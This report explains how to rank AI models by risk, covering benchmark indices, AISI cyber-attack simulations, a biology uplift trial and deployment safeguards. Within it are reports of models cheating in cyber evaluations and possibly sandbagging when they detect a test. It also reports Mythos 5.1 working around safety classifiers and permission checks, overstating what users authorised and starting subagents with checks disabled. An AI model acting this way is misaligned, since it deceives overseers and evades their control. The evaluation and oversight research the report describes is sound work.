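Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren's *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, sets out an alternative to estimating capability from training compute. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Benchmarks can measure whether a model meets this definition more directly than FLOP can, since benchmark scores also reflect the effects of better training data.

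The method starts with a choice of benchmarks. They should be widely accepted, publicly available, cheap to run (roughly under $1,000) and different enough from one another to cover a range of skills. The proposed set has six:

- MMLU-Pro, ten-option questions on many academic subjects
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes
- MATH-level-5, the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark
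- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs to fix
- MLE-bench, machine-learning engineering tasks

The worked example uses only the first four, with scores for 33 models. Hobbhahn and colleagues put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting the average score on each and dividing by how widely the scores vary. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA). Each model can be plotted as a point, with one axis per benchmark. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, the points form a long, thin cloud. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along that direction is its score on the first principal component. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this score as general capability.

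In their data, the first component accounts for 69% of the variation in scores, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. Let M, G, A and H be a model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The first component then gives this equation:

**Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30A + 1.98H − 5.25**

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because its scores vary least, so each extra point is more informative about a model. When we adjust for this spread, the four benchmarks count almost equally, with shares between 23% and 26%.

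The last step compares each model with a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. The example uses GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, comes close:

| Benchmark | Mistral Large | Multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.697 | 2.60 | 1.812 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.419 | 3.27 | 1.370 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.556 | 2.30 | 1.279 |
| HumanEval | 0.866 | 1.98 | 1.715 |

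The products add up to 6.176, and subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.93. With unrounded multipliers, Hobbhahn and colleagues get 0.94. Mistral Large therefore falls just short of GPT-4o and would not count as having high-impact capabilities. Four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond, which has 198 questions, would have put it over the threshold.

A plain average of the four scores gives the same order, with 63.5% for Mistral Large and 63.8% for GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a similar simplification, which is easier to explain and probably loses very little. PCA is most useful here for checking that scores on the four tests mostly rise and fall together.

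To save money, the full method stops testing weak models early. In the illustrative version, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. This is sensible for general models, but it would exclude a specialist model excellent at hacking and mediocre at academic questions before anyone tested its coding.

### How much to trust the score

To check whether the ranking depends on the choice of benchmarks, Hobbhahn and colleagues removed one benchmark at a time and compared the new order with the old using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau was between 0.91 and 0.93, which means that only 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs among the 33 models changed order. Even with only two benchmarks left, tau stayed at about 0.80 or higher.

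This is good evidence that the order doesn't depend on one test, but it cannot show that the scores were right. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering, while the older DeepSeek-V3 came fifth. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has 73% on MATH-level-5 compared with 48% for GPT-4o, which is hard to believe. The researchers estimated a few missing entries, and the Llama 2 score may be one of them. They describe the table as a proof of concept with many known failures, and warn that it may contain other cases like DeepSeek-R1.

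The DeepSeek-R1 error is dangerous in a risk ranking because it makes a capable model look harmless. A developer could also produce a low score on purpose. If a score is unexpectedly low, someone should therefore read the model's answers before accepting its rank.

The proposed test instructions also make scores lower than they could be. Models answer without worked examples and get only basic tools on agent tasks, because the aim is to compare models rather than find the best performance of each. The comparison works only if better tools would help all models about equally, and some may gain much more than others.

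### How quickly benchmarks age

The equation's maximum score is 4.90, which a model would get for 100% on all four tests, however much more it could do. In the example, OpenAI's o3-mini already scored 3.11, with 95% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval. Much stronger models have appeared since, and these two tests barely distinguish between them.

Hobbhahn and colleagues foresaw this and recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. Their own example threshold was out of date before the report came out. They picked GPT-4o in February 2025, but by July they thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. Their rule for retiring a benchmark is also too slow, because it treats a test as saturated only once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. The best three scores on HumanEval were 97%, 95% and 94%, so it would have stayed in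 use, although the researchers thought it might already fail to separate frontier models.

SWE-bench Verified failed for a different reason. OpenAI, which had introduced this version of the test, audited it in February 2026 and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Frontier models had also seen some of the problems in training. Faulty checks lower scores while prior exposure raises them, so nobody can simply correct the old results.

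Newer and harder tests have not lasted much longer. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model scored about 5% when the test launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on a corrected version. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar problem with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on a version built from flaws found in the previous three months. The new flaws may be harder, or Astra may have learned about the old ones in training. Either way, its score on the original test was a poor guide to how it would do against new flaws.

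If the threshold rises as models improve, a model that counted as high-impact in 2025 may fall below it in 2027, though it can still do everything it could before. This follows from the AI Act's definition, which compares models with the most advanced ones. Ranking the model as less risky makes sense only if defences have improved in the meantime, and benchmark scores don't measure that.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

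Epoch AI's main index deals with ageing better. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks and doesn't require every model to take every test. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers by working out how hard each paper was. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as:

**Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

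C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark results and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. The formula predicts 59% for GPT-5 on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. In September 2026 Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167, the highest value so far. For a model at that level, the formula predicts 85% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher on ARC-AGI. Harder benchmarks can replace the older ones without making the older results useless.

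The index also has error bars. These values come from two Epoch AI tables of leading models, published at different times:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |

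The intervals for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overlap, as do those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. The gap between o1-mini and Gemini 3 Pro is far too large to be due to chance. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year. When Epoch AI launched the index, a model that scored five points higher could complete tasks roughly twice as long in METR's tests. If that still held, the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and Astra would correspond to tasks about ten times as long.

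The ECI can also lack hard enough tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own version of the index, explains that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made the model's score less certain. Epoch AI warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks and that open-weight developers may do so more aggressively, so the index may overstate how close open models are to the best closed ones.

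Choosing a different mix of tests can change the order. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes its own index. According to noze, Astra scored 61.2 on an older version and came fourth of five models, 0.3 points ahead of its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. On the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) was using on 9 September, Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by six points and tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1. The change of version is the most obvious explanation for the difference. A ranking that treats first and fourth place as very different levels of risk depends heavily on the index publisher's choice of tests.

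### What a general score leaves out

How well a general score predicts a dangerous ability depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything they do, or they may have separate abilities that developers work on at the same time because customers want them all. In the first case, a general score is a reasonable guide to untested skills. In the second, a company could train a model heavily on computer security without changing its general score much.

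Epoch AI's data slightly favour the second explanation. The first principal component explained about half the variation in its benchmark results. The second component separated Claude models, which were relatively good at agent tasks and weaker at advanced mathematics, from GPT models. This pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence. Some other researchers have found one common factor, and others have found three. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in which models researchers test and to overly narrow sets of benchmarks.

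Even in the four-benchmark example, models with nearly equal general scores have different strengths. DeepSeek-V3 scores 1.83 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.78, but DeepSeek-V3 is about ten points better on MATH-level-5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than five points better on HumanEval. For someone worried about malicious code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet may deserve more attention despite its slightly lower general score.

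An ability that the benchmarks don't cover has no effect on the score. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the EU's list of risky capabilities and tendencies, and found a "profound misalignment" between the two. Adding a test of one dangerous skill would only partly help, because the other tests can offset it. In a plain average of five tests, a model that scores 50 points higher than its rival on hacking and 12.5 points lower on each of the other four gets the same overall score.

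Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, based on about fifteen cyber benchmarks, found that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. The early version of that model has a Cyber ECI but would be missing from a ranking by general ECI, because too few of its general benchmark results are available to calculate one.

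## Testing for dangerous capabilities

A general score can miss a dangerous ability, so testers also run dangerous-capability evaluations. They give a model a specific harmful task, such as breaking into a company's network, or a safe imitation of one, and record how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often gets access to models before release, has published detailed results from its cyber attack evaluations.

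### How testers build an evaluation

Testers begin with a threat scenario, a description of how harm could occur that is specific enough to test. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) lists four types of risk that developers must always assess under a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over autonomous models. Each type needs its own tests, written by people who know the field.

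The testers then turn the scenario into a task whose outcome they can check. In AISI's simpler cyber tests, the model passes if it retrieves a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by finding and exploiting a weakness in a small computer system.

A human baseline shows how hard a task is. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts 70 tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 need about one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. AISI also rates tasks by how long an expert takes. It timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, so some of the estimates could be very inaccurate.

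The number of attempts matters because a model's performance varies from one attempt to the next. AISI allows five attempts per task and reports the average success rate. A model with an average of 20% has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The 67% figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the 20% figure if the first failure sets off an alarm.

Finally, the testers choose a pass mark. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with an 80% success rate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a cyber time horizon of 16 minutes. A 50% pass mark would have produced a longer time horizon, so time horizons are comparable only when they use the same pass mark.

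### A simulated attack on a company network

Tests of single skills leave out much of the difficulty of a real attack, which may require dozens of steps in the right order. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with no login details and has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. This takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

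AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. In April 2026 it did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A ranking that counted only complete attacks would have scored Opus 4.6 the same as a model that could not complete the first step.

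OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts in the results The Decoder reported, and in three of ten in AISI's figures from May. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems.

In December AISI published results for a harder simulation called Zero Energy. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the counts and reflect only chance variation.

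| Model | Simulation | Complete attacks | 95% interval for success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

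Ten attempts are too few to tell similar models apart. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as three successes versus six would still appear about 37% of the time. The new success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the later version had improved.

A small improvement at each step can also take a model from failing most long attacks to completing most of them. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of them to finish three attacks in ten, and at 98.4% to finish six in ten. This calculation is a simplification, because real steps differ in difficulty and models tend to get stuck at particular ones.

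Zero Energy is harder because its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has stronger protections than The Last Ones, including automatic defences on individual machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models had to obtain an administrator's password hash, an encoded form of the password, in the research part of the network, and received no hints. Both Astra models designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt.

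Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. The five hours in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models had perfect scores, so in these results they differ only in time and cost.

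These results are impressive, but a set-up error helped the models by giving them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

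The test network's lack of a security team may matter a great deal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that each test a single skill. Average success rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra on network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on avoiding detection. If models are improving this slowly at avoiding detection, results from a network without a security team will increasingly exaggerate what models could do to a network that has one.

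### Levels that developers set for themselves

GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which ranks above High in OpenAI's safety framework. Under the framework, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

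GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, is also at this level. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The article also reports that in Irregular's tests the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system.

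The 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's evaluation remained unsolved, and no model broke into a fully protected target. Irregular had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Whether either model deserves the Critical label therefore depends on what "hardened" means and how many systems count as "many". Zero Energy fits the label's second condition fairly well, since the models had only a broad goal and invented their own methods. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI thinks this behaviour supports OpenAI's rating. OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious reading, which is reassuring because a lower rating would have made the model easier to sell.

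When a model crosses a capability level, its developer is committed to adding protections. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on high-risk cyber requests and accepted that the model would be less useful for some legitimate security work. Anthropic has also tied protections to capability levels. Vanschoren cites its AI Safety Levels, which in 2025 included measures to stop models from helping people make weapons, particularly biological ones.

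OpenAI gives a model a separate level for each type of harm. GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity but High in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) lists different tests for the High and Critical levels in biology. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches High for self-improvement, the ability to help develop better AI. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol has the same ratings in cybersecurity and biology but falls short of High for self-improvement, a difference that a single rank for "danger" would hide.

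The company decides whether its own model has crossed a level, but outside testers can check some of the evidence. Their findings can also change a model before release, even on a tight schedule. Besides AISI and Irregular, OpenAI has used SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished on 13 November, four days before the release. They found no distinct jump in biological capability. They also found that an early version rarely refused one kind of risky biological request when OpenAI's separate filters were off, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version.

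Some outside tests examine how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists work by AISI and Apollo Research under alignment.

Companies' written commitments give outsiders little to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. These scores assess documents, and a company may do more than it has promised. The same word may stand for quite different abilities at two companies, so comparing their levels requires comparing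 the tests behind them.

### How a dangerous model can get a low score

Testers can underestimate a model if, for instance, they don't give it suitable tools, good instructions or enough tokens. Getting a model's best performance is called elicitation. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons, so that its results stay comparable over time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under that limit, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed.

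The 2.5-million-token limit would matter even more on Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Under that limit it would almost certainly have failed every time, and someone ranking it might have concluded that it could not attack a hardened network. AISI used up to 100 million tokens in The Last Ones and still expected better results with a larger budget. AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

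A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial equipment, so its failure didn't show whether it could attack that equipment. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's tasks. The testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times, but a less persistent tester could have recorded them as a lack of skill.

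Some models recognise when they are being tested and could deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi worries that sandbagging might be involved in a slight fall in GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the High-level biology tests. That is possible, but a slight fall could have many ordinary explanations, and SecureBio also saw a mixture of gains and losses. Test awareness is still a good reason to trust a surprisingly low score less than a surprisingly high one.

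The last problem, that a test can be too easy to measure a model's limits, affects the strongest models most. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks could not measure the limit of its ability or distinguish it from a stronger model. METR has the same problem with its software tasks, and considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable. When several models reach the top of a test, the remaining differences between them are mostly noise and a poor basis for ranking.

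### How a high score can overstate danger

Simulations are easier than real attacks in some ways. The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for actions that would trigger an alert. Models may also reach the answer in a way that would not be possible outside the test. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This makes it risky to accept a pass without reading the record of what the model did.

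In biology, a person usually has to carry out what the model recommends, so hands-on skill matters as much as good advice. A test of written answers cannot measure that skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this skill directly in 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked by themselves on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They worked with a type of virus used to deliver genes.

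The trial's main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models did (5.2% of their group), as did five people without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had expected far more successes. With so few, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

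Other results suggest that the language models helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The language models could therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially. The researchers did this analysis after seeing how rare success was, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

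The small benefit is surprising because the models had scored well on biology benchmarks. It was small partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. Many participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

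The trial could overstate or understate what real attackers can do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials themselves, so a beginner working alone would probably do worse. But they were all beginners, so the trial provides very little evidence about trained biologists, who may get more from the same model because they can recognise a bad answer.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the trial ended. Newer models probably help beginners at least as much, so 1.42 is a fair starting point for the low end of a 2026 estimate, though that figure is itself uncertain. The upper limit of 2.62 can't be used in the same way, because it applies to the models and users in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. The reason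 for doubting benchmarks still applies to newer models. If a 2026 model answers more biology questions correctly, someone still has to test whether people achieve more with it in a laboratory.

### Ranking models when the scores are uncertain

Because of these errors, each model should have a range for each harm pathway instead of a single score. The bottom of the range is the hardest relevant task that the model has completed under known conditions. The top is the hardest task that the evidence cannot rule out. For cyber attacks, the ranges might look like this:

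| Model | Demonstrated | Not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Taking over a small hardened network with no security team, starting with some internal access | Attacking a network with a security team |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Taking over small, weakly defended networks | Solving Zero Energy |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% success on Irregular's network attack tasks | Solving Zero Energy with better tools or a larger budget |
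| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 | Completing The Last Ones with better tools |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first in the table on demonstrated capabilities. The table doesn't show whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.6 Sol ranks higher, because their results come from different tests. AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. Until it does, the missing result for Mythos Preview should not count as a failure.

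Results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, show why one test is not enough. On AISI's short tasks, it matched closed models released four months before it. In The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI trusts the short tasks more because there are more of them, but a ranker can report a lag of four to seven months, which is precise enough for planning.

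Passing a dangerous-capability test should change a model's risk rank more than failing one. Once someone has checked for cheating and faults in the test, a single success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions. A failure may come from a small budget, poor tools, a refusal or bad luck. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. Repeated failures count for more when the testers tried hard to get a success, gave the model a large budget and checked that it wasn't refusing or deliberately underperforming.

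Which end of the range to rank by depends on the decision. A company choosing protections against a harm that could be catastrophic should rank by the top, because it may not get a second chance. A regulator who must justify a restriction to a court will probably need to use the bottom. An evaluator with a free week should test the model with the widest range, as Murray and colleagues' advice on uncertainty implies.

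Testing every model this thoroughly would cost too much. Vanschoren proposes reserving the expensive tests for models that pass a general capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This approach could miss specialist models too, so models should first get a cheap test for each serious pathway. Results should also be dated, because capabilities change quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. Even at the estimated rate, the best model's time horizon would grow about 2.4-fold in six months, so a model that led the ranking in spring could be well behind by autumn.

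## Deployment context: access, tools, safeguards and behaviour

Testers usually measure a model's dangerous capabilities with its protections switched off, but most people never use it in that state. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights (parameters). Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

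Anthropic screens Fable's cyber traffic in two stages. A probe that reads the model's internal activity checks every conversation and passes on anything that looks related to cyberattacks. A second language model then examines those conversations, and the system combines both results to determine which ones to block. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. These classifiers flagged all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the company treats Fable's cyber performance as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

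Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 on ExploitBench, which here awards up to 16 flags for progress towards a working attack on Chrome's V8 engine. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* gives 5.56 for Opus 4.8 in an earlier run. The two versions therefore belong far apart in a ranking for cyber misuse, with Mythos near the top and Fable beside Opus 4.8 as long as the classifiers hold. For harm from ordinary bad advice, Fable should rank above Mythos because it is open to the public. Anthropic's conclusion that Fable adds nothing over Opus 4.8 may be slightly too broad, since Fable answers requests to find flaws in source code and blocks them only for compiled programs.

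The checklist below covers what a ranker needs to know besides capability. As before, N is the number of opportunities for harm, p is the chance of harm and S is the size of the harm.

| Context | Ask for | Good evidence | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Number and kind of users at each access level | Records of refused applications and closed accounts | Changes the number of attackers (N) |
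| Tools and permissions | Every tool, password and network the system can use | Configuration files, and a trial in which a forbidden action fails | Changes how much the system can finish alone (p) |
| Setting | What follows a wrong output, and who would notice | The share of planted errors that staff catch | Changes both p and the size of harm (S) |
| Safeguards | Results for each product, not only for the model | Long attempts by skilled outsiders to get past them | Lowers p for misuse |
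| Security of the weights | Who could copy the parameters | Break-in tests by an outside firm | Sets the chance that the developer's controls stop applying |
| Propensity | How often the system exceeds its instructions | Logs of real work, and tests by outsiders | Adds harm that no user intended |

### Who has access

"Limited access" is a vague term, so a ranker should ask for numbers. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives cyber defenders its strongest models, grew in June 2026 from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests fixes for a person to review. Claude Security gives every Claude Enterprise customer access to some of Mythos's skill through a narrow interface, so it should have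 its own entry in the ranking, probably between Fable and Mythos.

Vetting users reduces the number of attackers and also changes who they are. In an invented example, a public model has 10 million users, and one in 100,000 of them wants to attack someone, which makes 100 attackers. Vetting could exclude nearly all of them, but an outsider could still steal a vetted user's login. If each vetted organisation has a 1% chance a year of losing a login to a capable attacker, 50 organisations would have an average of one theft every two years, and 200 would have two a year. Expanding a trusted-access programme can therefore raise the risk even if every new member is honest.

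Access can also vary within one product. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An evaluator testing from a single account would see either the standard refusals or the broader ones, but not both.

### Tools, permissions and setting

A chatbot that only writes text needs a person to carry out its suggestions, but the same model with a company's passwords and a command line can act before anyone reads its output. The provider's description of the model's permissions is weak evidence of what it can do, because permissions can fail. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started further agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored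 responses, which would still allow up to 1,000 in 10 million.

Human approval is also less useful when a system takes many actions at once. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes an engineer who asked Fable 5.2, the November successor, to build a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (agents that it starts and directs) around the clock for eight days. Nobody could have approved every step, so the limits on what the subagents could access had to be correct before the work began.

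The harm a model's mistakes cause depends on the setting. If a hospital's model drafts 1,000 drug orders a day and gets one wrong, it makes 365 errors a year. If pharmacists catch 95% of them, about 18 reach patients. If the pharmacists come to trust the model and catch only 70%, about 110 do, even though the model is no worse. Hospital managers can measure the catch rate by planting errors and counting how many the staff find.

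For a model used in a power grid, a ranker should find out whether it advises an operator or switches equipment itself, whether separate hardware would reject a dangerous command, and how quickly staff could restore power by hand. In a code pipeline, the automated process that tests and publishes software, one bad change to a shared component can spread to every program that uses it. The damage to each machine may be small, but the owners may not know that an AI system wrote the change. The ranker therefore needs to know how many programs depend on the component and how quickly the component's owner can withdraw a release.

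To assess the risk of catastrophic misaligned behaviour, Anthropic looks for systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act autonomously and conceal what they are doing. Evaluators can check reliance and access without testing the model, so they can use these two criteria first to narrow a long list of deployments.

### Safeguards

A model's test results can be misleading about the products built on it. Anthropic sent its models clearly harmful requests in seven languages and measured how often the models did not help. It ran the test through the API without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives a model) and on claude.ai, its chat product, which has one.

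| Model | Harmless answers, API | Harmless answers, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |

Fable 5.1 ranks last through the API, with a failure rate of 5.33%, and nearly ties for first on claude.ai, with a rate of 0.47%. That is an elevenfold difference, though the weights are the same. The grading was strict, and many failed answers discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. Still, a company that builds an app on the API writes its own instructions, so the claude.ai result is weak evidence of how that app will behave.

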